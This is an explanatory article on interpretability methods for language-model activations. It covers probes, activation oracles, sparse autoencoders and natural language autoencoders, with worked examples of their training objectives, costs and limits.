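# Explaining a neural network's activations without human labels: what is gained and what is lost

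## Activations, labels and what counts as a faithful explanation

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of this work concerns activations, the lists of numbers that a network produces at each stage of processing. These numbers determine what the network does next, but people cannot interpret them just by looking. Researchers have therefore built methods that turn an activation into something readable, such as a yes or no, a few named concepts or a paragraph of English.

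Many of these methods learn from labels, which describe what an activation contains and come from either a person or a known fact about the input. Sparse autoencoders, which write an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, and natural language autoencoders, which write it as text, do not use labels to measure success. Their training instead favours explanations from which the original activation can be accurately reconstructed. It is an open question how far an accurate reconstruction is a reason to believe the explanation.

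### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input "Paris is in" has three tokens. The model assigns each token a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. Suppose a model uses only four per token, and the token "in" starts as (0.2, 0.0, 1.1, 0.0).

The lists then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms each position on its own. Each block computes an update and adds it to the numbers already in the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes both blocks as writing into the residual stream, the running total at each position.

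In the example, the first attention block might take information from "Paris" and add (0.0, 0.9, 0.0, 0.3), after which the MLP block might add (0.5, 0.0, −0.4, 0.0). The total is now (0.7, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3), which is the activation at layer one, position three. Each layer has one activation per position, so three tokens in a sixty-layer model give 180 activations. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the final layer's activation at the last position, with "France" presumably near the top.

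It would be convenient if each number stood for one thing, so that 0.9 in second place meant "something French". In general it doesn't. No operation in the residual stream singles out the individual numbers, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a concept may lie along any direction, meaning any fixed set of proportions across the whole list. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

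h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the direction for one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept for the current input. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model has far more of these directions than it has numbers in the list, so the directions must overlap. Barez and colleagues treat the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions, and superposition in large language models as unproven. Either way, researchers have to find the φs themselves.

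### Methods that learn from labels

The simplest labelled method is the probe. To build one for French, a researcher collects a few thousand passages, half in French and half in English, runs the target model (the model under study) on each, and saves the activation at the last token of, say, layer ten. Each saved activation gets a label, 1 for French and 0 for English. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that

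p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

comes out near 1 on the French activations and near 0 on the English ones, and tests the result on passages held back from the fitting. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, so fitting a linear probe amounts to looking for one direction that separates the two groups. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes on hidden states have recovered syntactic parse trees, factual associations, the truth or falsehood of statements, and even the correct answer in cases where the model's output was wrong.

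A probe gives one number about one concept. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned a language model to answer any question in English about activations. Descriptions of activations are hard to collect, so they started from instructions whose content they knew. If the instruction is to talk like a pirate, anyone can write the right answer to a question about how the assistant speaks. They paired such questions and answers with activations from the conversation to make training data. The abstract of *LatentQA* calls this data "pseudo-labeled", which is fair because the label describes the instruction, and the activations may not reflect it.

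Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this recipe. An activation oracle receives a prompt that contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars denote a vector's length. The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h, which lets one oracle accept activations from layers with very different scales. Training used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a hidden system prompt, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle received activations from one to twenty consecutive tokens and had to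 predict up to twenty tokens on either side.

Karvonen and colleagues call the last task self-supervised because it can use any text without human annotation. Its correct answers still come from a known fact about the input, the neighbouring words. The training never checks an answer against the activation itself.

### The case against relying on labels

Nobody can look at an activation and write down what it contains, so every label is a proxy, a fact about the input that somebody expects to find in the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) accept that this limits their own evaluations as well as other people's training data.

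Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the answers in the LatentQA data are often hard to retrieve from the accompanying activations, and that such examples may directly encourage an oracle trained on them to guess. Suppose 70% of the hidden prompts in a training set ask for a formal tone and 30% for a playful one, and a certain activation contains no information about the tone. The oracle does best in training by answering "formal" with probability 0.7. It never learns to answer "The activation does not show this", because that is never the right answer in the data. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often guesses wrongly and was not trained to express uncertainty.

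Bauer and colleagues tried to improve the labels. They had a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the later part that the earlier part's text would not answer but its activations plausibly might. These labels are better targeted, but they depend on a second model's judgment of what an activation plausibly contains, which is what is in dispute.

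Paying people to label is expensive and noisy, and the noise is the stronger objection. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, studied image networks, where raters say whether a concept appears in a picture. They estimated that fully checking one explanation of one neuron with three raters costs about $600, and they measured a rater error rate of 13%. At that rate, most of the tags for a rare concept will be wrong. If ten pictures in a thousand contain a lizard, a rater will correctly tag about nine of them and wrongly tag about 129 others. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing more carefully which pictures to show and weighing the ratings with Bayes' rule, so expense need not decide whether to use human raters. But their raters judged pictures, and even perfect ratings of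 pictures would not directly show what a neuron represents.

Broad coverage is harder to achieve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that label-trained readers can learn only from cases where researchers have some way of knowing what the activation encodes. Those cases are narrow, and the readers must generalise to all others. The objection has force, but label-trained readers do sometimes generalise. The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues extracted secrets that fine-tuning had put into a model, although their training included no activations from fine-tuned models. However, researchers can confirm such a success only when someone already knows the secret.

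Probes and oracles also depend on a person choosing the right question. A probe for French doesn't show whether the passage concerns medicine. An oracle accepts any question, but a person still has to think of it. Auditors of a new model often start with a vague sense that something is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought of the right question when a Claude model answered an English prompt in Russian.

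A question can also suggest its own answer. When we ask an oracle whether the target model represents the user as a nurse, "yes" is a plausible reply whatever the activation encodes. Suppose the oracle answers "yes" 90% of the time when the activation encodes "nurse" and 50% of the time when it does not. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that the activation encodes "nurse" by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Now suppose an explainer describes the activation without being asked a question, and mentions nursing in 40% of the cases where the activation encodes it and 1% of the others. It misses more than half of the true cases, but a mention multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.01, or 40.

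Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, give examples of prompted guesses. While a model worked on circular arrangements of plates, they asked an oracle whether the model was considering alternatives. The oracle replied that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. These are stock items in school mathematics, roughly what one would expect if the oracle had detected only that the text was a word problem and guessed the rest. In another experiment, on politically censored topics, the oracle answered as well or better with no activation injected, because it had started as a copy of the model under study and its weights already contained the censored facts.

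The argument from prompting has a limit, which the nurse example obscures by assuming a figure of 1%. An explainer that isn't asked a question can still favour certain themes, and a theme that appears in its descriptions of half of all inputs is very weak evidence when it appears again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the unprompted method, report that its explanations also make false claims at a substantial rate. They defend it on the grounds that an oracle's false claims are harder to spot, because the question supplies a theme to build them around.

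### What labels provide

We know what a score of 0.97 from a French probe refers to because the probe was trained on examples already labelled for French. Without labels, the meaning has to come from somewhere else, and the data alone may not be enough to determine it. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows this with a small example in which activations take only two values, u and v, each half of the time.

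One account of these data has two concepts, a and b. Concept a is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two cases out of three and v in the third. Concept b is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. The share of u is then 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as observed. A second account has two equally common concepts, c and d, where c always produces u and d always produces v, so the share of u is again 1/2. Both accounts fit the data equally well, but they differ in what v indicates. In the first, v is equally likely to come from concept a or concept b, while in the second it always comes from concept d. More unlabelled activations would never decide between the accounts, but a modest number of labelled ones could.

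The problem also arises outside toy cases. Squires and Ravikumar cite findings that the same sparse autoencoder, retrained from a different random starting point, can recover very different concepts from the same activations. They propose working out which assumptions about the concepts would make the answer unique. Writing explanations in English does not by itself solve the problem, because a score based only on how well the activation can be rebuilt from the text does not require the words to have their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their reconstruction objective requires the text to bear any relation to what the activation contains.

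Labels also make it possible to count mistakes. In one test, Bauer and colleagues used an oracle on a target model that had a secret word. Because they knew the word, they could report that the oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time, and that answers given in at least eight of ten attempts were right 94.3% of the time. Both figures help a user decide when to trust the tool. Oikarinen and colleagues could likewise measure the picture raters' 13% error rate only because they had reference labels for comparison. Developers of label-free explainers also need to know what to expect when they test them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs in five settings chosen because the researchers could anticipate what the activation would encode. So hardly anyone proposes to give up labels altogether, and the disagreement is over whether an explainer should learn from them.

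### True of the text, encoded, used

An error rate depends on what counts as an error, and a sentence in an explanation can be right in one sense and wrong in another. In an invented example, a customer writes: "I live in Lyon. I bought three lamps at 20 euros each and one arrived broken. How much do I get back?" The model answers "20 euros". An explainer is given the activation just before the answer and produces the sentence "A customer in France wants a refund for a lamp that cost 20 euros."

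Is the customer in France? The email says so, more or less, and anyone can check. The claim is true of the text.

Whether the activation encodes that the customer is in France is a separate question. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the activation has only two numbers, the price of the lamp and a 1 or 0 for whether the customer is in France. For a customer in France and a lamp priced at 20, h = (20, 1). A probe on the second number would separate customers in France from the rest without error, so the activation does encode this information.

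Suppose the remaining layers compute the refund as 1 × (first number) + 0 × (second number). Changing the activation to (20, 0) leaves the answer at 20 euros, while changing it to (30, 1) makes the answer 30, so the answer depends only on the price. Half of the explanation is therefore irrelevant to why the model said "20 euros", although all of it is true and a probe would confirm it. A faithful explanation correctly states the part the activation plays in producing the output, so it would have to leave out France or say that the country doesn't affect the answer.

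A probe can show that information is available in a network's activations, but not that the network causally uses it. *What do your logits know?* treats this as well established, and Barez and colleagues warn that later computation may never use what a probe can decode. Philosophers make the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criteria for saying that a model represents a property. The activations must bear information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for an activation to misrepresent the property.

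Because an activation can misrepresent the input, a claim can also fail the check against the text and pass the other two. Suppose the customer lives in Paris, Texas, and names no currency, and the model quotes the refund in euros. If the activation encodes "France", and altering that part of it makes the model quote dollars instead, then "a customer in France" is false of the email but faithfully describes the model's mistake. Someone who graded explanations only against the input would mark this one wrong, and could not grade claims about what a model plans to write next, because the input contains no fact for those claims to match.

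What counts as "encoded" depends on the reader. A capable reader can compute 391 from an activation that carries the numbers 17 and 23, whether or not the target model ever multiplied them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports the common view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex probe may infer features it doesn't, and cautions that the evidence supports some such assumptions better than others. The lamp example shows that this view is too generous to linear probes, since the country number is very easy to read even though it is idle. The concern about complex probes still holds, and it applies to language models, which are among the most complex readers anyone has tried. Jakkli and colleagues call one version of this problem text inversion. An oracle reconstructs the words near an activation and infers its answer from them itself, as any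 model with access to the text could have done.

"Used" also needs qualifying, because a model may use information for one output and not for another. If the customer's next message asks which postal service to send the lamp back with, the country may matter a great deal. Harding ties her criteria to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* objects that a representation ought to help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city. That seems right for a general theory of representation. But an experimenter can alter an activation only on particular inputs and observe particular outputs, so in practice "unused" means unused for the outputs the experimenter checked.

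A reconstruction score counts both numbers in the lamp example, whether or not the network uses them. An explanation must include both the country and the price for someone to rebuild (20, 1) from it.

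## How reconstruction replaces human labels in training

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to output a copy of its input. Its first half, the encoder, turns the input into an internal code, and its second half, the decoder, turns the code back into an estimate of the input. Training adjusts both halves to shrink the difference between the input and the estimate. This requires no human labels, because the input itself is the target output.

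The task is trivial unless something restricts the code. If the input is (20, 1) and the code can hold two numbers, the encoder can simply copy them, and the code will be no easier to read than the input. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the traditional restriction is to make the code smaller than the input, which forces the network to find a concise description. Engineers call such a restriction a bottleneck.

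Suppose every input has the form (x, 2x), such as (3, 6) or (5, 10). The encoder then needs to store only one number, x, and the decoder can output x and its double. The encoder could also store −7x, with a decoder that first divides by −7. Both versions rebuild the input perfectly, so training on reconstruction alone does not favor the one a person would find natural. Any method that replaces labels with reconstruction therefore needs something else to make its codes readable.

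### Sparse autoencoders and the naming of directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a code much larger than its input, but only a few entries of the code may be active at once. This suits the superposition hypothesis, provided that a model uses only some of its many concept directions on any one input. The encoder computes a strength for each direction in the dictionary, setting negative values to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions in those strengths:

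ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, each d is a learned direction, each f is its strength for the current activation, and c is a constant offset. In the classic version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The directions usually have a fixed length of one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making every direction longer and every strength smaller.

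Suppose h = (3, 4), there is no offset, and the dictionary has three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ reconstruct h exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single direction. Using 4.95d₃ lowers the loss slightly further, to 0.4975, because the smaller strength reduces the penalty by 0.005 and adds only 0.0025 of error. The penalty therefore makes a sparse autoencoder slightly less accurate even when a perfect reconstruction is available. Some later designs avoid this by fixing the number of active directions instead of penalising their strength.

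The directions also change during training. If many activations lie close to (0.6, 0.8), a dictionary that contains this direction has a lower total loss than one that doesn't, so training tends to produce it. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* applied the method to the residual stream and MLP blocks of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and presented it as a way to find interpretable features without supervision.

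People judge whether the directions are interpretable only after training, and Šekrst and Geld point out that unreadable directions could meet the training objective equally well. The directions in a finished dictionary are numbered but unnamed, so a person or a language model has to name each one by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. If direction 4,117 is strongest on "I'd like my money back", "refund within 30 days" and "reimbursed in full", the name will probably be "refunds". EleutherAI, a research group that automated this step, gives the naming model example sentences with the direction's strength marked after each active token. The model also receives the words that the direction makes more probable as the next token, so it has hints about what the direction does in the network as well as what activates it.

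Researchers then score a name by how well it predicts where the direction will be active in new text. This test does not distinguish a name that describes what the direction does from one that describes something correlated with it. In the example, all three sentences might come from complaints. The names "refunds" and "complaints" would then predict equally well until the text included a refund request that wasn't a complaint. Šekrst and Geld describe naming as the slowest stage of the process and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

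Even with better naming, the dictionary is also limited to explanations that are weighted combinations of entries from a fixed list. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a method cannot express a concept that its list does not cover. A dictionary might have directions for Russian, for vodka and for foreign accents, but no good way to express that the user's first language is really Russian.

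### Text as the code

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary text as its code, so it has no dictionary of entries to name. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a design of this kind in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens. Kit Fraser-Taliente later developed the NLA method as a fellow at Anthropic and published it with colleagues in May 2026. The group credits Roger and Greenblatt with having had the idea independently, and Roger with early advice on the project.

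Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, published in March, had arrived at the same method by borrowing an idea from machine translation. A sentence translated from language A to language B and back should be close to the original, which makes it possible to train translators without paired examples. Activations and their descriptions have no paired examples either. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, treat the two projects as independent inventions of one method.

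Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public introduction to the work, notes that nobody can check an explanation against the activation directly. The researchers therefore define a good explanation as one from which a second model can accurately rebuild the activation, and they train the explainer to produce such explanations.

### From an activation to text and back

The method needs three copies of a language model. One is the target model, whose weights stay fixed. The second becomes the verbalizer, which writes the explanation, and the third becomes the reconstructor, which reads it.

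The target model reads a passage of text, and the researchers save its activation h at one token position and one layer, which is about two thirds of the way through the network in most of the Claude experiments. They then rescale h to a length of one.

The verbalizer then receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. Normally a model would begin by looking up the placeholder's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace this embedding with h, multiplied by a constant. For open models they recommend a constant near the 75th percentile of the activation lengths at that layer, which makes the inserted vector much longer than an ordinary embedding. They suspect that this helps because each early layer adds its own update to whatever passes through,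 and a long vector changes proportionally less on its way to the depth where the weights can interpret it. They have not studied this carefully, although they found that the choice of constant matters a good deal. (Chalnev's version instead adds the activation to the verbalizer's own activation at layer one, as activation oracles do.)

The verbalizer then writes text one token at a time, sampling each token from the probabilities it computes, so the same activation can produce a different explanation on every attempt. The prompt asks for four or five short snippets, and the text must stay under 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train on activations from passages longer than that, so the verbalizer can't copy out everything the target model read.

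The reconstructor receives only the explanation, in a prompt that presents it as a text to summarise. It is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that produced h, because later layers don't affect an activation at that depth. This makes the reconstructor smaller than the verbalizer. For Llama-3.3-70B, kitft's collection *NLA Models* lists 71 billion parameters for the verbalizer and 47 billion for the reconstructor, which stops at layer 53 of 80.

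The reconstructor's own activation at the last token of its prompt, x, is the raw material for the estimate. It cannot serve as the estimate directly. As Šekrst and Geld explain, x is the network's state after reading a prompt with a description inside it, while h is the state of the same layer in the middle of the original passage, and the two kinds of state lie in different regions of the space. A learned affine map, which multiplies x by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, carries the one region onto the other:

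ĥ = A·x + b

Chalnev's system and that of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues both turn an activation into an explanation, then reconstruct the activation from that explanation. They differ only in what the reconstructor uses. Chalnev's takes a learned weighted average of the activations at all the explanation's tokens, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use only the activation at the last token.

### Scoring the round trip

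The score for one round trip is the squared error between the original and the reconstruction, and the training loss is its average over many activations and many sampled explanations:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

When both vectors have length one, this error depends only on the angle between them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues write it as

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. The error therefore runs from 0 through 2 to 4. For h = (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ = (0.8, 0.6), the two differences are 0.2 each, so the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and 2(1 − 0.96) is again 0.08. The rescaling has a price. The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) become identical, so an NLA trained in this way has no reason to describe how strong an activation is overall.

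An error of 0.08 is hard to judge without knowing how much the activations vary in the first place. If they all point in nearly the same direction, a reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave the same answer would also have a small error. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) corrects for this:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the bottom of the fraction is the error of always guessing the average.

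For example, a data set might contain the activations (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), whose average is (0.6, 0.6). Using this average as every reconstruction gives squared errors of 0.52, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.52, with a mean of 0.28. If an NLA reconstructs the second activation perfectly and the other three with a squared error of 0.08 each, its mean squared error is 0.06 and its FVE is 1 − 0.06/0.28, or about 0.79. A mean squared error of 0.28 would give an FVE of 0, and a larger one would give a negative FVE.

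FVE is computed only from vectors, so an FVE of 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of the statements in the explanations are true. FVE figures from different projects also aren't always comparable. According to the notes to *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, an independent NLA for one of Google's Gemma models, another common choice of baseline would raise its score by about ten percentage points without changing the reconstructions.

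### Two updates from one score

Training must improve both the reconstructor and the verbalizer, and it uses the same reconstruction error for both. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It predicts an activation from an explanation the verbalizer has just written, and an optimiser adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to the original activation h. A sparse autoencoder's weights are adjusted in the same way.

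Gradient descent on the reconstruction error does not work directly for the verbalizer, because its output is made of separate words. In a sparse autoencoder, slightly increasing a feature's strength slightly changes the reconstruction, and calculus shows which way to adjust the strength to reduce the error. There is no such small adjustment between writing "lamp" and writing "chair". But the verbalizer's weights do smoothly control the probability of each word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, which tries out actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward for an explanation is the negative of its reconstruction error.

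Some activations are easier to rebuild than others, so a reward of −0.3 alone is not enough to judge whether an explanation was good. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which accounts for this by comparing explanations of the same activation. The verbalizer writes several explanations, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

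In the earlier example of the customer in Lyon who wants a refund for a broken lamp, the verbalizer might write four candidate texts for the activation just before the answer. The texts and errors here are invented.

| Candidate text | Error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer reports a broken lamp; a refund in euros comes next | 0.2 | −0.2 | +1.26 |
| A shopper writes to a French lamp shop about a refund | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.63 |
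| A school arithmetic problem about prices | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.63 |
| A letter to a friend about life in Lyon | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.26 |

The mean reward is −0.4, so the four rewards differ from it by +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The squares of these differences average 0.025, so the standard deviation is about 0.158. The first candidate's advantage is 0.2 divided by 0.158, or 1.26, and the other advantages are calculated the same way. For activations like this one, the update makes every token of the first two texts somewhat more probable and every token of the last two less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

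GRPO gives every token in a text the same advantage. Training therefore makes "French lamp shop" more probable along with the rest of the second candidate, even though the email doesn't say that the shop is French. It also makes "Lyon" less probable, although the last candidate is right about Lyon. These errors should partly cancel over many groups, because a word that doesn't help the reconstruction will appear in both good and bad texts. Still, Chalnev lists finer credit assignment among the improvements he would like to try, since GRPO doesn't use the information in the reconstructor about how each token affected the result.

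A candidate's advantage also depends on the other candidates in its group. The second candidate would have had a negative advantage if the other three errors had been 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger groups make the comparison steadier but take more compute. Chalnev drew four candidates per activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) drew eight in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. ceselder also drew eight in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, and says a large batch and group reduce noise.

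In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the error as the reward. In the example, this changes the advantages to +1.40, +0.46, −0.72 and −1.14, so the best text gets more of the credit. They introduced the logarithm because a few activations in one Gemma model were far longer than the rest and produced enormous errors. They later removed that problem by rescaling every activation to length one. In informal tests, training without the logarithm was slower but led to noticeably better writing at the same FVE.

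Both updates happen at once on each batch. The reconstructor serves as a fixed scorer for the verbalizer's reward within a step, but between steps it adapts to how the verbalizer writes. If the verbalizer began to write "Tuesday" whenever an activation concerned refunds, the regression update would train the reconstructor to associate "Tuesday" with refunds, and writing "Tuesday" would then earn high rewards. The −7x example from the simple autoencoder shows the same effect with numbers instead of words.

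A penalty for drifting away from the verbalizer's original style works against this. The quantity involved, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token have moved from those it had before reinforcement learning began:

KL = sum over tokens of p_now · log(p_now / p_start)

Suppose a word's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If we lump all other words together, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the probability instead rises from 0.001 to 0.8, as it might for a nonsensical word, the divergence is about 5.0, which is 26 times as large. With the weight of 0.01 that Bazzani and Mossing use, the penalties are roughly 0.002 and 0.05.

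So the penalty is large for gibberish and bizarre uses of words, and very small for plausible mistakes. If the original verbalizer would have written "Lyon" half of the time and "Paris" the other half, the penalty for one that now writes "Paris" 80% of the time is small, whether or not Paris is correct. The penalty keeps the text fluent, but it doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

### The return of judgement

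The penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it starts with, so the starting point matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first started with plain copies of the target model, but training was unstable. A language model doesn't normally receive its own middle-layer activations in place of a word, and the verbalizer produced nonsense when given them. In some of these early runs, the text became garbled while FVE rose. Explanations are scored by how well the activation can be reconstructed from them, so garbled text can score well even though it is useless to a reader.

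The researchers' remedy was a warm start, a round of supervised training before reconstruction training. They cut passages of text at random points and saved the target model's activation at the last token before each cut. They then gave the text, without the activation, to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They told Claude to concentrate on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer.

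One of the passages concerns a purge at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off in the middle of the name "Joseon". Claude's answer mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle, the expectation that an account of a cabinet meeting will follow, and the need to complete the name. These labels are sensible guesses about what a model might be tracking at that point, but Claude never saw the activation and would have given the same answer if the target model had been tracking something else. The warm start also shares the weakness that Bauer and colleagues criticised in question-and-answer data, since the activation may retain only part of what Claude read and the verbalizer can learn to guess the rest.

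Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit the harm by using mostly general text and few conversations. A history book, for example, contains no AI assistant whose thoughts Claude might imagine based on its own. They did not carefully study how well this worked.

The warm start, which trains only on Claude's guesses, typically brings FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reconstruction training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the warm start alone achieves about half of the final score. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so later gains take longer. If going from step 10 to step 100 adds 0.1, adding another 0.1 takes until step 1,000.

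Other groups have used the method to improve reconstructions by similar amounts, so it works outside the company that introduced it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on three open models and reached about 0.75. The NLA that ceselder trained for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, went from 0.53 to about 0.78 in 800 steps.

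The warm start has a lasting effect on the explanations as well as on the score. Claude wrote its answers in short paragraphs with topic headings, and the verbalizers still write that way after reconstruction training. They also tend to end with a remark about the final token, as Claude was instructed to do. It is harder to say how much of the content also persists, which Zhang and Turner investigated by altering the guesses in the warm-start data.

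No particular set of labels is essential. Bazzani and Mossing had a smaller Claude model write only two or three features for each position, at five positions in each of 100,000 web documents. Chalnev used no summaries and instead started his verbalizer on about 50,000 of the question-answering and token-prediction examples used to train activation oracles. He expects the choice of starting labels to matter. He suggests that if a verbalizer starts out describing, the reconstructor learns to work from descriptions and reconstruction training reinforces the habit, whereas one that starts out guessing the original text will get better at guessing it.

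Training can also reintroduce labels at the end. After the main training, Bazzani and Mossing added a short phase in which a language model compares each explanation with the source text and its likely continuations, and adjusts the reward according to how many of the explanation's claims are accurate.

People or models name a sparse autoencoder's directions after reconstruction training has fixed them. In an NLA, they supply the words before that training, which then changes how the verbalizer uses them. This saves the labour of naming thousands of directions but makes the judgements behind the words harder to inspect. Anyone who doubts the name "refunds" for direction 4,117 can look up the sentences on which it was active and propose a better name, whereas the influence of Claude's guesses is spread through all the verbalizer's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their method unsupervised,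 which is accurate only for the stage that produces the improvement from 0.3 or 0.4 upwards.

### What training and use cost

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute here because the verbalizer must write each candidate explanation in full before it can be scored. In each of 500 training steps, Bazzani and Mossing generated eight candidates for each of 256 activations. That comes to just over a million explanations of up to 150 tokens each, for a target model of only eight billion parameters.

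For Gemma-3-27B, a model more than three times larger, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on sixteen Nvidia H100 processors to raise FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Those 576 processor-hours would cost about $1,700 at a rental price of three dollars an hour, an amount a university group could afford. The figure excludes the warm start, however. The largest commercial models are also far bigger, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the whole sequence of stages may be prohibitively slow and costly at that scale.

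NLAs still require a lot of compute after training. An SAE encodes an activation with little more than one matrix multiplication, while an NLA generates about 500 tokens to explain one. Explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript therefore takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and they rule out applying NLAs to every token that a model produces during its own training, which might be feasible with SAEs and probes. Bazzani and Mossing have tried averaging up to 256 neighbouring activations and explaining the average, which would reduce the 10,000 explanations to about 40. Averaging preserves information present throughout a stretch of text but dilutes information that appears at a single token.

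Each NLA is also trained for one layer of one target model. Auditors often receive a fine-tuned version of a model, and according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training a new verbalizer for each one costs more than the audit itself. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried reusing the original NLA on lightly fine-tuned versions of four open models and found that reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for the largest, Llama-3.3-70B.

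## What theory says a good reconstruction can show

A high reconstruction score comes with a theoretical guarantee about the model's output, but it doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove the guarantee in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* for methods that turn an activation into a code and back.

Suppose we replace the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ and let the remaining layers run as usual. Suppose also that a change to the activation can never change the output by more than L times the size of that change. Then

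output error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where both errors are root-mean-square averages over inputs. A perfect reconstruction therefore leaves the output exactly as it was.

In the example of the broken lamp, the activation (20, 1) held the price and a 1 for a customer in France. The refund depended only on the price, so L is 1. A reconstruction of (19.5, 0) is off by √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12, so the bound is also about 1.12. The refund changes by only 0.5, because the larger error is in the number for France, which the model doesn't use. Kůr and colleagues also found errors well below the bound in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The output error was about a quarter of the bound for reconstructions just before the final layer and about a tenth for those slightly earlier, partly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affected the output.

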